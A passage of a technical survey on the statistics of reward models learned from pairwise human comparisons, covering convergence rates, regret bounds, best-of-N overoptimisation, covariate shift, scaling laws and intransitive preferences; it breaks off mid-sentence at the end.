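Marteau-Ferey and colleagues state the source and capacity conditions in terms of H. The source condition becomes f* = H^r v. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the effective dimension is df(λ) = Tr(H(H + λI)^(−1)), because the variance of a choice, σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), equals the curvature of the loss. If people's choices deviate from the model, the variance and curvature differ, and the definition of df(λ) uses the actual variance of the loss gradient. For ridge-penalised logistic regression with r between 0 and 1/2, they obtain the following rates, without constants.

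| Assumptions | Squared bias | Variance | Best λ | Excess risk | Data needed to halve it at r = 1/2, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f* in the RKHS | λ | 1/(λn) | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| Source | λ^(2r+1) | 1/(λn) | n^(−1/(2r+2)) | n^(−(2r+1)/(2r+2)) | 2.8 times |
| Source and capacity | λ^(2r+1) | λ^(−1/α)/n | n^(−α/(1+α(2r+1))) | n^(−α(2r+1)/(1+α(2r+1))) | 2.4 times |

The last row has the same exponent as ridge regression on scores.

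### From the Hessian back to the covariance

H depends on the unknown reward, so a developer cannot compute it before fitting. C_Δ depends only on the responses. If no true gap exceeds G, every comparison has a weight between σ′(G) and 1/4, so in every direction

σ′(G) C_Δ ≤ H ≤ ¼ C_Δ.

The ordered eigenvalues of H are therefore within constant factors of those of C_Δ, and both operators have the same α. Marteau-Ferey and colleagues use only the upper inequality, which is enough for the capacity condition. Transferring the source condition from C_Δ to H also requires the lower inequality.

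The source condition at r involves the operators raised to the power 2r. An inequality between two positive operators still holds when both are raised to the same power up to 1 (the Löwner-Heinz inequality), but it can fail for higher powers. For r up to 1/2, a reward that satisfies the source condition for C_Δ therefore also satisfies it for H, with a norm R at most κ^r times as large. With κ = 22,028 and r = 1/2, that factor is 148. For r above 1/2, a reward could be less smooth relative to H than to C_Δ, so the source condition has to be assumed for H directly.

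The curvature constant also appears when a bound on excess risk is used to bound the error in the reward. For a pair with a true reward gap of 10, a fitted gap of 7 raises the expected logistic loss by only 0.0007. The same error of 3 on two equally good responses raises it by 0.86, over a thousand times as much. In both cases the excess risk correctly measures the error in the choice probabilities. But for pairs where one response is much better, a low logistic loss gives a developer who uses the size of the reward gap little assurance that it is accurate.

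The constant κ describes the worst pair, whereas H averages over all pairs. If most comparisons are between responses of similar quality, H is close to ¼C_Δ in most directions. It is much smaller in directions that vary only in lopsided comparisons, and these directions are likely to include rare but serious defects.

The dangerous instruction from earlier appears in one response in 10,000 and lowers the true reward by 5. At λ = 0.001, ridge regression on scores fitted a penalty of 0.45. With the same λ and unlimited data, penalised logistic regression fits a penalty of 0.09 if comparisons pair responses at random and the responses in each pair are otherwise equal. Recovering half the true penalty requires λ to fall to about 0.0000055, compared with 0.0001 for scores. At λ = 0.001 the fitted gap is wrong by almost 5, so the quadratic approximation around f* does not apply to this feature.

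### Constants inside the theorem

The constants in the bound of Marteau-Ferey and colleagues depend on whether the bias is small enough for the quadratic approximation to hold. If the bias is less than half the radius of the region where the curvature is nearly constant, the factors multiplying the bias and variance are at most 414. Otherwise they can be as large as 256e^(6D‖f*‖), where D is the largest distance between the feature vectors of two responses to the same prompt. For D‖f*‖ = 5, this is about 3 × 10^15.

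If r is positive, the exponential factor eventually disappears. The squared radius is at least λ/D², and the squared bias is at most R²λ^(2r+1), which shrinks faster as λ falls. The number of comparisons needed depends heavily on R. For r = 1/2 and D = 1, the argument requires λ ≤ 1/(4R²). If R = 500, as for the dangerous instruction in the scored example, λ must be at most one in a million. With α = 2 and a capacity constant of 1, the λ prescribed by the theorem gets that small only after about 10^12 comparisons.

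As before, much of this may come from a loose proof, but Marteau-Ferey and colleagues cite a construction by Hazan and colleagues in which the exponential factor does appear at moderate sample sizes. The construction uses labels that no logistic model explains, so the factor is a greater concern where people's choices depart from the Bradley-Terry model.

### Iterated ridge and smooth rewards

Ridge-penalised logistic regression saturates at r = 1/2, as ridge regression on scores does. Iterated ridge removes this limit. Under squared loss it refits the residuals, but a binary choice leaves no residual that another logistic regression could take as its labels. Beugnot and colleagues instead rewrite each round as

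f_(k+1) = the minimiser of (average loss of f) + (λ/2)‖f − f_k‖²,

starting from f₀ = 0. The penalty now applies to the distance from the previous estimate instead of the distance from zero. For squared loss, the two versions are identical.

As under squared loss, p rounds have qualification p, so the method attains the optimal exponent whenever r is at most p − 1/2. Beugnot and colleagues give an example of a very smooth target, with r = 10 and no capacity condition, where one round gives an excess risk of order n^(−2/3) and ten rounds give n^(−20/21). Halving the excess risk therefore takes 2.1 times the data with ten rounds, compared with 2.8 times with one. The constant in the variance grows linearly with p, which is a reason not to add rounds indefinitely. They suggest continuing only while the loss on held-out data improves.

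They tested the rates on synthetic binary labels drawn from a logistic model, with inputs spread evenly over an interval, a spline kernel with α = 2, and targets of known smoothness. For each sample size they took the λ with the lowest excess risk and averaged over 100 runs. The measured exponents were as follows, with the theoretical values in brackets.

| Rounds | r = 0.25 | r = 3.25 | r = 10.25 |
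|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 (0.75) | 0.73 (0.80) | 0.72 (0.80) |
| 3 | 0.75 (0.75) | 0.83 (0.92) | 0.87 (0.92) |
| 8 | 0.79 (0.75) | 0.95 (0.94) | 0.98 (0.97) |

A smoother target gives almost no improvement after one round, but after eight rounds it gives about as much as the theory predicts. The test favours the theory because the inputs are one-dimensional and the labels follow the assumed model exactly.

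### Gradient descent on the logistic loss

Gradient descent on the logistic loss is closer to how developers train reward models, but its theory is less complete. In *Early stopping for kernel boosting algorithms*, Wei, Yang and Wainwright (2017) study gradient descent in an RKHS for several losses, including the logistic. They average the estimates from all steps up to a stopping time of order n^(α/(1+α)). The squared error is then of order n^(−α/(1+α)), the optimal rate at r = 0, and they prove a matching lower bound for logistic models. The constant in the error bound contains 1/m², where m is the smallest curvature of the risk over a ball around f*. Wide reward gaps can make m small and the constant very large.

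In their simulations, a stopping time of (7n)^(2/3), which has the theoretical exponent for their kernel, came close to the best stopping time in hindsight. Exponents of 1/3 and 1 did much worse. But the target ranged only from −0.25 to 0.25, which kept every choice probability between 44 and 56 per cent, so the simulations did not test the wide gaps at which the constant matters.

In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) obtain the same exponent, up to logarithms, for the last estimate instead of the average. They assume Gaussian features and an ideal stopping time that depends on f*. A smoother target does not improve their exponent. For targets outside the RKHS, they prove an exponent of (2r+1)/(2r+2), which is the rate under a source condition alone and does not improve with fast eigenvalue decay.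 They also show that stopping is necessary because, with at least as many feature directions as observations, some function fits every label perfectly and gradient descent increases the norm without limit. The fitted probabilities then approach 0 and 1, and the expected logistic loss on new data goes to infinity.

| Estimator, with logistic loss | Smoothness covered | Status of the optimal exponent |
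|---|---|---|
| Ridge | r from 0 to 1/2 | proved |
| Iterated ridge, p rounds | r up to p − 1/2 | proved |
| Gradient descent, averaged and stopped early | r = 0 | proved |
| Gradient descent, last estimate | r = 0 | proved for Gaussian features and an ideal stopping time |
| Gradient descent exploiting a higher r | r > 0 | extrapolated from squared loss |
| All spectral filters together | any r | no known theorem |

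The theorems behind the table concern binary labels in general. They apply to independent comparisons because each comparison is an ordinary logistic-regression observation with feature vector φ(x) − φ(x′). A theorem for all spectral filters would first need a definition of a filter under the logistic loss. Spectral cut-off, for instance, would have to discard the weak directions of H, which depends on the unknown f*.

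Early-stopped gradient descent plausibly avoids saturation on comparisons as it does on scores, because the two problems are nearly the same close to f*. But gradient descent starts at f = 0, where every comparison has a curvature of 1/4, and the curvature changes as f does, so an analysis around f* does not describe the whole path. The earlier finding that gradient descent has about half the error of ridge regression on a smooth reward is therefore still an extrapolation when applied to comparison data.

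### Choosing which pairs to compare

The curvature constant matters much less if the learner can choose the pairs. In the bandit setting, a learner repeatedly selects two responses, sees which one a person prefers, and tries to minimise regret, the total shortfall of the selected responses relative to the best one. It doesn't need to measure large gaps between responses precisely, because it can discard a response once it is clearly inferior. Comparisons among the remaining good responses each provide close to the maximum information of 1/4.

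The algorithm of Kayal and colleagues works in rounds and discards unpromising responses after each. Once the first round has been long enough, every remaining pair has a preference probability between 1/4 and 3/4, so 1/σ′(Δ) is below 6, and the regret bound uses 6 in place of κ. But for the first round to be long enough, their proof requires a total number of comparisons that grows roughly like κ⁴, and κ⁴ is over 10^17 for κ = 22,028. This requirement is probably very pessimistic, because the algorithm had lower regret than an earlier method in their experiments, including one that recommended restaurants from Yelp reviews.

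*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* reaches a similar result without rounds. Its algorithm picks the two responses jointly, favouring pairs with high estimated rewards and an uncertain difference in reward. The main term of the regret bound depends on the curvature when the best response is compared with itself, which is always 1/4. The constant κ multiplies a second term that grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons T. For a linear reward with d features, the bound is of order 2d√T + κd³, up to logarithms. With d = 10 and κ = 22,028, the second term is larger until T reaches about 10^12, so here too κ still dominates the guarantee at realistic sample sizes. In simulations with 30 responses and 2,000 comparisons, this algorithm and that of Kayal and colleagues had similar regret. The paper attributes the higher regret of other methods to their dependence on κ.

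The constant κ remains in some active settings. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* studies decisions that unfold over H steps, where a person sees two complete sequences of actions and says which they prefer. Its regret bound is still multiplied by κ. Each step can add at most 1 to the reward, so the gap between two sequences can reach H, and κ grows like e^H, from about 22,000 at H = 10 to 485 million at H = 20. Chance also affects how each sequence turns out, which makes it hard for the learner to set up comparisons between sequences with similar rewards. The regret per episode still goes to zero, but when the eigenvalues decay like 1/j², its bound falls only like K^(−1/12) after K episodes, so halving the bound takes 4,096 times as many episodes.

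None of these results applies to a fixed dataset, because they all depend on choosing later pairs based on earlier answers. In a fixed dataset the gaps are already set, and a pair with a gap of 10 carries almost no information whichever estimator is used. The goal also differs, because a bandit learner can discard bad responses, but a reward model has to score them too, and for many prompts at once.

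A developer who can still ask for more comparisons can estimate a wide gap with fewer of them by dividing it into smaller steps. Measuring a gap of 10 directly, with a standard error of 0.5, takes about 88,000 comparisons. If the same prompt has four intermediate responses that divide the gap into five steps of 2, roughly 950 comparisons give the same precision, or about 190 per step. With a fixed dataset, this works only if the dataset already includes the intermediate comparisons.

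## From reward error to the quality of the chosen responses

The rates for kernel estimators bound a reward model's average error, but a developer uses the model to choose responses. A small average error does not ensure good choices and is not necessary even for perfect ones. The amount of reward lost to errors depends on how close the best responses are to the alternatives in true reward and on how far selection moves away from the training data.

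### Three measures that can disagree

Squared error is the average of (f̂(x) − f*(x))², after subtracting each prompt's average from both rewards because comparisons do not determine that average. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the fitted reward puts in the right order. Regret is the average over prompts of f*(a*) − f*(â), the true reward lost by choosing the response with the highest fitted reward, â, instead of the best response, a*.

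Suppose four responses to one prompt have true rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Three reward models might score them as follows.

| Fitted rewards | Squared error | Pairwise accuracy | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 0.80 | 100% | 0 |
| 2.4, 2.6, 1, 0 | 0.18 | 83% | 1 |
| 3, 0, 1, 2 | 2.00 | 50% | 0 |

The model with the smallest squared error is the only one that picks the wrong response. The top-row model shrinks every reward to a fifth of its size, as heavy regularisation might, without changing the ranking. The bottom-row model orders half the pairs wrongly, but it still ranks the best response first.

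High pairwise accuracy is even less reassuring with many candidates. If a model ranks 100 responses correctly but puts the worst one first, it gets only 99 of the 4,950 pairs wrong. Its regret is then as large as possible, even though its accuracy is 98 per cent.

### Converting squared error into regret

Squared error still limits regret when the number of responses is finite. Let e(a) = f̂(a) − f*(a) be the error on response a. The model picks â only if f̂(â) ≥ f̂(a*), so

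f*(a*) − f*(â) ≤ |e(a*)| + |e(â)|.

The two errors together must be at least as large as the true gap they reverse. The square of their sum is at most twice the sum of their squares, and hence at most twice the sum of e(a)² over all k responses to the prompt. If the k responses are equally likely and the squared error is ε², averaging over prompts gives

regret ≤ √(2k) · ε.

For the model in the table with a squared error of 0.18, the bound is 1.2 and the actual regret is 1. The regret would equal the bound if the errors on the top two responses were exactly −0.5 and +0.5 and the model broke the resulting tie the wrong way.

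The regret bound scales with the square root of the squared error ε², so the exponent of its rate is half as large. With α = 2 and r = 0, the squared error falls like n^(−2/3) and the regret bound like n^(−1/3). Halving the regret bound therefore takes 8 times the data, while halving the squared error takes about 2.8 times. For comparisons, the constant in ε² also depends on the curvature of the logistic loss and the coverage of the comparison graph.

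### Clear winners and the margin condition

The square root assumes that errors fall exactly where they can reverse a choice. If the best response usually wins by a wide margin, small errors are harmless on most prompts. The margin condition makes this precise by requiring that, for every t > 0, the best response beats its nearest rival by t or less on a share of prompts no greater than

c · t^(m/(1−m)),

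for some constant c and an exponent m between 0 and 1. At m = 0 the condition is empty. At m = 1/2 the share of close contests is at most proportional to t, which is typical if margins have no special tendency to be small. As m approaches 1, narrow margins become so rare that the best response almost always has a clear lead.

Luo and colleagues state the condition in terms of the probability that a person prefers the best response. In one of their examples, each prompt has two responses and this probability is spread evenly between 1/2 and 1, so m = 1/2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward margin of t corresponds to a probability of at most 1/2 + t/4, so at most 10 per cent of prompts in the example have a margin of 0.2 or less.

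The condition improves the regret bound in a few steps. Choose a threshold t and separate the prompts according to how much reward the model loses on them. Any loss is at least as large as the margin. If a prompt has a positive loss of at most t, its margin is also at most t, so all such prompts together contribute no more than

t · c · t^(m/(1−m)) = c · t^(1/(1−m)).

On a prompt with a loss above t, the sum of the two errors, E, is at least the loss and therefore exceeds t. The loss is then at most E²/t, and these prompts contribute at most 2kε²/t. The two contributions balance when t is of order (ε²)^((1−m)/(2−m)), which gives

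regret of order at most (ε²)^(1/(2−m)).

No argument based on squared error alone can improve this exponent. If the share of prompts with a margin below t is as large as the condition allows, and the errors are just large enough to swap the top two responses on each of those prompts, the regret is of exactly this order.

Luo and colleagues prove the weaker exponent 1/(3−2m). They also separate close contests from clear ones, but they bound the loss only by the maximum reward wherever the error exceeds the threshold. The share of such prompts is at most of order ε²/t², so their second term has a factor of 1/t². The argument above has only 1/t because it bounds the loss from a mistake by the errors that caused it. The following table assumes that the squared error falls like n^(−2/3).

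| m | Exponent 1/(2−m) | Data needed to halve the bound | Exponent 1/(3−2m) | Data needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 8 times | 1/3 | 23 times |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 4.8 times | 1/2 | 8 times |
| 0.8 | 5/6 | 3.5 times | 5/7 | 4.3 times |
| m → 1 | 1 | 2.8 times | 1 | 2.8 times |

A model with low regret can still often miss the best response, because many of its mistakes may be between responses of nearly equal quality. Luo and colleagues show that the share of prompts with a wrong choice is at most of order regret^m. With m = 1/2, a hundredfold reduction in squared error lowers the regret bound by a factor of 22, but the bound on wrong choices by a factor of only 4.6.

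A bound on the largest error would be more useful when margins are wide. If no error exceeds δ, the model can lose reward only where the margin is at most 2δ, and the regret is of order at most δ^(1/(1−m)). If every margin exceeds 2δ, the regret is zero. For scored responses and a Matérn kernel with α = 2 and r = 0, Fischer and Steinwart's bound on the squared largest error has an exponent just under 1/3. The resulting regret bound is tighter than the one from average error when m is above about 2/3.

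### An experiment with ambiguous labels

Luo and colleagues tested how ambiguous labels affect regret. Each synthetic prompt was a point in ten dimensions with two possible responses. The two rewards were equal and opposite and followed a sine curve. A small neural network learned from 16,384 comparisons, with 8,192 more for evaluation during training. In 10 to 80 per cent of these comparisons, the researchers replaced the true preference probability with a random number between 0.4 and 0.6. They measured regret on clean test data. As the share of ambiguous labels grew, regret increased and varied more between runs under both the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models.

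The result shows that uninformative labels make the chosen responses worse, but it doesn't test the exponent, because the true reward and its margins were the same at every noise level. Near a point where the sine curve crosses zero, the reward gap grows in proportion to the distance from that point, which corresponds to m = 1/2. The noise level changed only how informative the labels were. If a fraction q of them are effectively coin tosses, the information about a small gap is multiplied by (1 − q)². When q is 80 per cent, 16,384 comparisons of nearly equal responses carry about as much information as 655 clean ones. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the fitted gaps would be too small but would still have the right sign, so the regret would go to zero.

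Luo and colleagues suggest that developers may need to filter out ambiguous samples. In their experiment the ambiguity was random, so filtering would remove only noise. But real comparisons are often ambiguous because the two responses are almost equally good, and discarding these informative pairs could make it harder to identify the best of several good responses.

### Selection moves away from the training data

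The bound √(2k) · ε treats all k responses as equally likely and grows with k, which is very large for a language model. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N candidates and the reward model picks one. The density ratio is a response's probability under the policy that uses the reward model, divided by its probability in the training data. A response can be selected only if it is among the N candidates, so if these come from the same distribution as the training responses, the ratio is at most N. If a response outscores a fraction u of all responses and ties are negligible, the ratio is exactly N·u^(N−1), which is close to N for the highest-scoring responses and almost zero for those that score much lower.

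The average squared error on the selected responses is therefore at most N times the error on the training distribution. At N = 64, an error of 0.04 on the training distribution gives a bound of 2.56. This is too loose to be useful, because a model that gives every response the same score has a squared error of only 1 before selection if true rewards have a variance of 1 within each prompt. Lowering the bound to 0.04 would require reducing the error on the training distribution 64-fold, which takes 512 times as much data if the error falls like n^(−2/3).

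The bound is pessimistic for some errors and accurate for others. If the errors are Gaussian with variance 0.04 and unrelated to the true reward, best-of-64 selection raises the squared error only to about 0.047 and loses about 0.05 of a possible gain of 2.34. The squared error before selection is also 0.04 if the model scores all responses perfectly except for one in 625, which has a true reward of 0 and a fitted reward of 5. In this second case, if the other rewards are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, selection has the following average results.

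| N | Fitted reward of the choice | True reward of the choice | True reward with a perfect model | Squared error of the choice | Bound, 0.04N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.47 | 1.41 | 1.42 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 64 | 2.60 | 2.12 | 2.34 | 2.4 | 2.56 |
| 500 | 4.12 | 1.36 | 3.04 | 13.8 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 4.65 | 0.65 | 3.24 | 20.0 | 40 |

Flawed responses have little effect when there are eight candidates, but with 1,000, at least one is present 80 per cent of the time and is chosen because it has the highest fitted reward. As the number of candidates N grows, the fitted reward of the chosen response keeps rising while its true reward peaks at around N = 100 and then falls, a pattern called overoptimisation.

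### Policies trained with a penalty

When developers train the language model instead of selecting among its outputs, they usually penalise moving away from the original policy by ρ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio under the new policy. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the original probability of each response x by e^(f̂(x)/ρ) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for fitted rewards between 0 and 1, the density ratio then lies between e^(−1/ρ) and e^(1/ρ). The upper limit is about 64 when ρ = 0.24, the same as for best-of-64, and rises to about 22,000 when ρ = 0.1.

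The penalty also changes how the error converts into regret. Let the value of a policy be its average true reward minus ρ times its KL divergence from the original. The policy built from f̂ falls short of the best possible value by exactly ρ times its KL divergence from the best policy. Since KL divergence is quadratic for small changes, this shortfall equals

(variance of f̂ − f*) / (2ρ),

with the variance taken within each prompt under some policy between the two. The density ratio of that policy obeys the same limits, so the shortfall is at most e^(1/ρ)ε²/(2ρ). The exponent on the squared error is 1, without any margin condition. This is consistent with the result of Wu, Yang and colleagues that a shortfall of δ requires on the order of 1/δ comparisons, not 1/δ².

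The improvement comes with a large constant and a more lenient objective. At ρ = 0.24, the constant is about 134, so a squared error of 0.0004 allows a shortfall of up to 0.054 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. The objective is more lenient because the shortfall excludes any reward that the penalty prevents the policy from gaining.

All these limits assume that the original policy produced the training responses. If an older language model wrote them, each limit is multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities that the original policy and the older model give a response. For example, if each token (word fragment) is 5 per cent more likely under the original policy, a response of 200 tokens is about 17,000 times more likely.

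The largest density ratio can greatly overstate how much the error of a linear reward grows under the new policy. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a coverage constant C, the smallest number for which the within-prompt covariance under the new policy is at most C times that under the training policy in every direction. C never exceeds the largest density ratio and can be far smaller. For example, if the features are Gaussian and the new policy favours high values of a linear reward, the mean of the features shifts but their covariance does not, so C is 1 even though the density ratio has no upper limit.

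C can be large when a rare feature becomes common. If dangerous instructions rise from one response in 10,000 to half of all responses, the density ratio is 5,000 and C is about 2,500. Kim and colleagues prove that the dependence on C is unavoidable in the worst case. For any method that learns only from n pairs written by the original policy, there are problems where the KL divergence from the target policy to the learned one is at least of order C/n once n is large. Collecting new comparisons from the updated policy helps because each sufficiently large round improves the coverage of the next.

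### What spectral theory proves about the shift

Statisticians call this problem covariate shift when the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of scores for a given input stays the same. For reward models, the second condition means that people would judge a response the same way whichever policy produced it. The known theorems for spectral filters cover scored responses and squared loss.

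If the density ratio is bounded, the filters need no modification. Fan, Guo and Shi (2025), in *Spectral Algorithms under Covariate Shift*, prove that the filters keep the minimax rate on the new distribution for targets in the RKHS, up to the filter's qualification. Best-of-64 has a bounded density ratio, so the shift changes the constant in the rate but not the exponent. The constant can matter more than the exponent, as the earlier figure of 512 times the data shows.

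When the ratio w(x) is unbounded, the usual remedy is to multiply the loss on each training response by w(x), so that a weighted average over the training distribution equals an ordinary average over the new one. But if a few responses have enormous weights, their noise dominates the fit. Fan and colleagues therefore require all moments of w to be finite and to grow no faster than a stated limit. The weighted filters then have a squared error of order n^(−(2r+1)/(2r+2)), which does not improve with fast eigenvalue decay. With α = 2 and r = 0, halving the squared error takes 4 times the data instead of 2.8 times. Reducing every weight above a threshold D to D limits the noise but adds some bias, and with a suitable D the exponent comes arbitrarily close to the optimal one.

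*Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (Liu and Guo, 2025) extends these results to targets outside the RKHS. With a bounded ratio, the rate is optimal if 2r + 1 exceeds the embedding index, which measures how strongly a single response can influence the fit. Without a shift, the condition is weaker, and only 2r + 1 + 1/α needs to exceed the index. Liu and Guo conjecture that this weaker condition is also enough under a bounded shift. For kernels with the lowest possible index, weighting without clipping is nearly optimal even for unbounded ratios, if 2r + 1 exceeds 1/α. For other kernels, clipping is nearly optimal for targets inside the RKHS but possibly not for those outside it. With α = 2 and r = −1/4, the proven exponent with clipping is about 1/3, while the optimal exponent is 1/2.

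The weights w may be unknown. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, estimate them from unlabelled responses. They first estimate the ratio of the new distribution to a mixture of the new and the old, which is bounded even when w is not. They then clip this estimate and convert it into an estimate of w. To keep a nearly optimal rate (among rates that ignore eigenvalue decay) for every target in the RKHS that the filter can exploit, they need up to n² unlabelled responses from each distribution, where n is the number of scores. For 10,000 scores that is 100 million, or one million if the bounded ratio is smoother. This requirement is easier to meet here than it would be in medicine, because language models can easily generate unlabelled text.

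A more serious difficulty is that these theorems assume the new distribution is fixed in advance, whereas a reward model's own errors determine which responses its policy favours. The simple N-fold bound still applies, because it holds for every distribution whose ratio is at most N, including one that depends on the fitted reward. The theorems for weighted filters may not apply, because each reweighted fit would produce a different policy, and so a different set of weights.

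### How the best achievable reward grows with data

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measures how overoptimisation depends on the amount of preference data. It uses Gao, Schulman and Hilton's (2023) design, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for people and smaller proxy models learn from its choices. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward first rises like √K, where K is the KL divergence from the original policy, and eventually declines. They also varied the dataset size but found no clean law for its effect.

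Aouad and colleagues begin with a theoretical model in which every response has an independent Gaussian reward with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of all responses admissible. M, their letter for the number of training comparisons, limits what a policy can know, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The expected gain over the original policy is then at most

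σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The K term arises because a policy close to the original can't concentrate on very rare responses. For best-of-N selection, the standard formula K = log N − (N − 1)/N gives 3.17 at N = 64, so the limit is 2.52σ. A perfect reward model gains 2.34σ. The term with M is roughly the expected maximum among the admissible responses that appear in the data. Comparing all pairs among about √(2M) responses comes within a constant factor of the limit, even with noisy Bradley-Terry labels. In practice, K should grow like log(pM), since a smaller K leaves information unused and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

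In the experiment, the gold model had 70 billion parameters and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A fixed language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 separate pairs per prompt, or 300,000 comparisons. The researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-N selection to 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 candidates each. They recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached at any N, and fitted curves of the form a + b·g(M) to ten proxies at a time. The table gives the share of variance that each curve explains for the smallest proxy.

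| Labels | g = √(log M) | g = log M | g = √M | g = M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noiseless | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| Bradley-Terry noise | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |

The square-root-logarithmic curve also explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variance for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. Replacing best-of-N with a policy that reweights responses exponentially, as a KL penalty does, made little difference.

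The data clearly favour slow, logarithmic growth over √M or M, but they give much weaker evidence for √(log M) over log M. These two are almost linearly related over this range, where log M rises from 6.4 to 12.6 and √(log M) from 2.5 to 3.6. For the smallest proxy, a statistical test could not distinguish the two curves, and log M fitted slightly better with noisy labels. The test favoured √(log M) for both larger proxies with noiseless labels.

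Increasing M also increased the number of prompts and training steps. The researchers used 300 comparisons for every prompt, so M = 600 means two prompts. Each training step used 600 comparisons and each proxy saw its data once, so training took one step on the smallest dataset and 500 on the largest. Some of the improvement could therefore come from more varied prompts or longer training. The researchers chose N using the gold reward on the evaluation prompts, which a developer would not have, so the law describes the best achievable stopping point.

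Kernel theory can produce the same curve from a different assumption. In the theoretical model, comparisons give no information about responses outside the data, whereas a kernel generalises to similar responses. Suppose a kernel estimator's squared error falls like n^(−a). The regret bound then stays constant if N grows in proportion to n^a. Since the best of N Gaussian rewards is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average, the guaranteed gain is about √(2a log n), minus a constant. With a = 2/3, this grows at a rate between those of Aouad and colleagues' upper and lower bounds. The square-root-logarithmic shape therefore doesn't show which account of generalisation is right. It may mainly reflect how slowly the maximum of many Gaussian rewards grows.

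A model generated the labels and rewards in the experiment. Gold scores on the four prompts the researchers examined were skewed towards low values, so they did not exactly match the Gaussian assumption. With Bradley-Terry noise, 33.6 per cent of the labels contradicted the gold ranking, so even a perfect proxy would have agreed with only 66.4 per cent of them. A proxy can therefore choose excellent responses despite low agreement with noisy labels.

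### Designing queries for the eventual policy

A developer who knows how the reward model will be used can collect data to suit that purpose. Bhatia, Guo and Steinhardt (2023) formalise this idea in *Reward Learning as Doubly Nonparametric Bandits*, where both the reward and the policies are functions in RKHSs. The learner chooses which policies to query, receives noisy values of their true reward, fits the reward by ridge regression and outputs the policy with the highest estimated reward. Bhatia and colleagues bound that policy's excess risk for any set of queries, then choose the queries that minimise the bound. The resulting rate depends mainly on the eigenvalues of an operator that combines the two spaces. Varying how fast these eigenvalues decay shows how the number of queries must grow with the size of the reward class or the policy class.

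A two-feature example shows why the best queries need not imitate the eventual policy. Suppose that each query measures the weight of either accuracy or length, with noise of variance 1, and that an error in the accuracy weight matters 100 times as much as an equal error in the length weight. If a share p of n queries goes to accuracy, the expected weighted error is

1/(pn) + 0.01/((1 − p)n).

Splitting the queries equally between accuracy and length gives 2.02/n. Splitting them in proportion to importance also gives 2.02/n, and leaves only 1 per cent for length. The minimum is 1.21/n, reached by splitting them in proportion to the square root of importance, with 91 per cent for accuracy and 9 per cent for length.

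Kim and colleagues design comparisons, rather than assuming numerical feedback as Bhatia and colleagues do. Their preferential G-optimal design adapts a method from ordinary regression that minimises the largest prediction variance. Their design depends only on the features, so a developer can compute it before training. Kim and colleagues prove that combining it with samples from the policy makes two rounds enough, regardless of the original policy's coverage.

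Choosing which responses to compare could reduce the number of comparisons most when a feature is rare. If one response in 10,000 contains a dangerous instruction, random pairing needs about three million comparisons to produce the roughly 600 containing one that are needed to estimate its penalty with a standard error of 0.5. A design can achieve this reduction only if the features already represent danger, because it can't select pairs using a property that the features leave out.

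## When no single reward explains the preferences

The error bounds so far assume that some true reward f* generates the choices. Misspecification can mean that f* exists but lies outside the RKHS, or that no reward reproduces the choice probabilities. In the first case, with a flexible enough kernel, the error still falls with n, but more slowly, as the rates for negative r show. In the second, the error stops falling at some positive floor, however large n or the model becomes. Excess risk relative to the best function in the RKHS leaves out this floor, so excess loss here means the loss above that of a predictor that uses the true choice probabilities.

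### A cycle made by three consistent groups

Suppose three equally large groups of annotators judge answers A, B and C. The first group ranks them A > B > C, the second B > C > A, and the third C > A > B, and everyone always chooses according to their ranking. The preferences then form a Condorcet cycle, in which two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

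Under the Bradley-Terry model, a choice probability p requires a reward gap equal to its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Each two-thirds majority requires a gap of 0.69, so the three gaps around the cycle would have to add up to 2.08. But for any single reward, the gaps around a cycle add up to zero, so no reward can produce all three majorities.

If people compare the three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same reward. Its average logistic loss is 0.693, while the true probabilities give 0.637, so the expected excess loss cannot fall below 0.057. Estimating the two free reward gaps from n comparisons adds about 1/n. The expected excess loss is therefore about 0.067 with 100 comparisons, 0.0567 with 10,000 and 0.0566 with a million.

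The floor remains even when the groups are less decisive. Suppose each group follows its own Bradley-Terry model, with rewards of 4, 2 and 0 for its first, second and third choices. Each group then has a true reward, but no single reward explains the pooled preferences. The pooled majorities are 59 per cent and the floor is 0.017.

A floor can also exist without a cycle. If 73 per cent prefer A to B, 73 per cent prefer B to C and 73 per cent prefer A to C, the ranking is consistent, but under the Bradley-Terry model the first two percentages imply 88 per cent for the last pair. The floor is then 0.011, and the fitted ranking is still correct.

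### What the theorems prove about the floor

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, study a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It applies the same logistic loss to a difference of scores, so their results carry over to reward models. They take three independent responses to a prompt, add up the log-odds around the triangle, square the sum and average it. This quantity, the triangle-curl, is zero exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds. For any class of rewards, the lowest excess loss is at most

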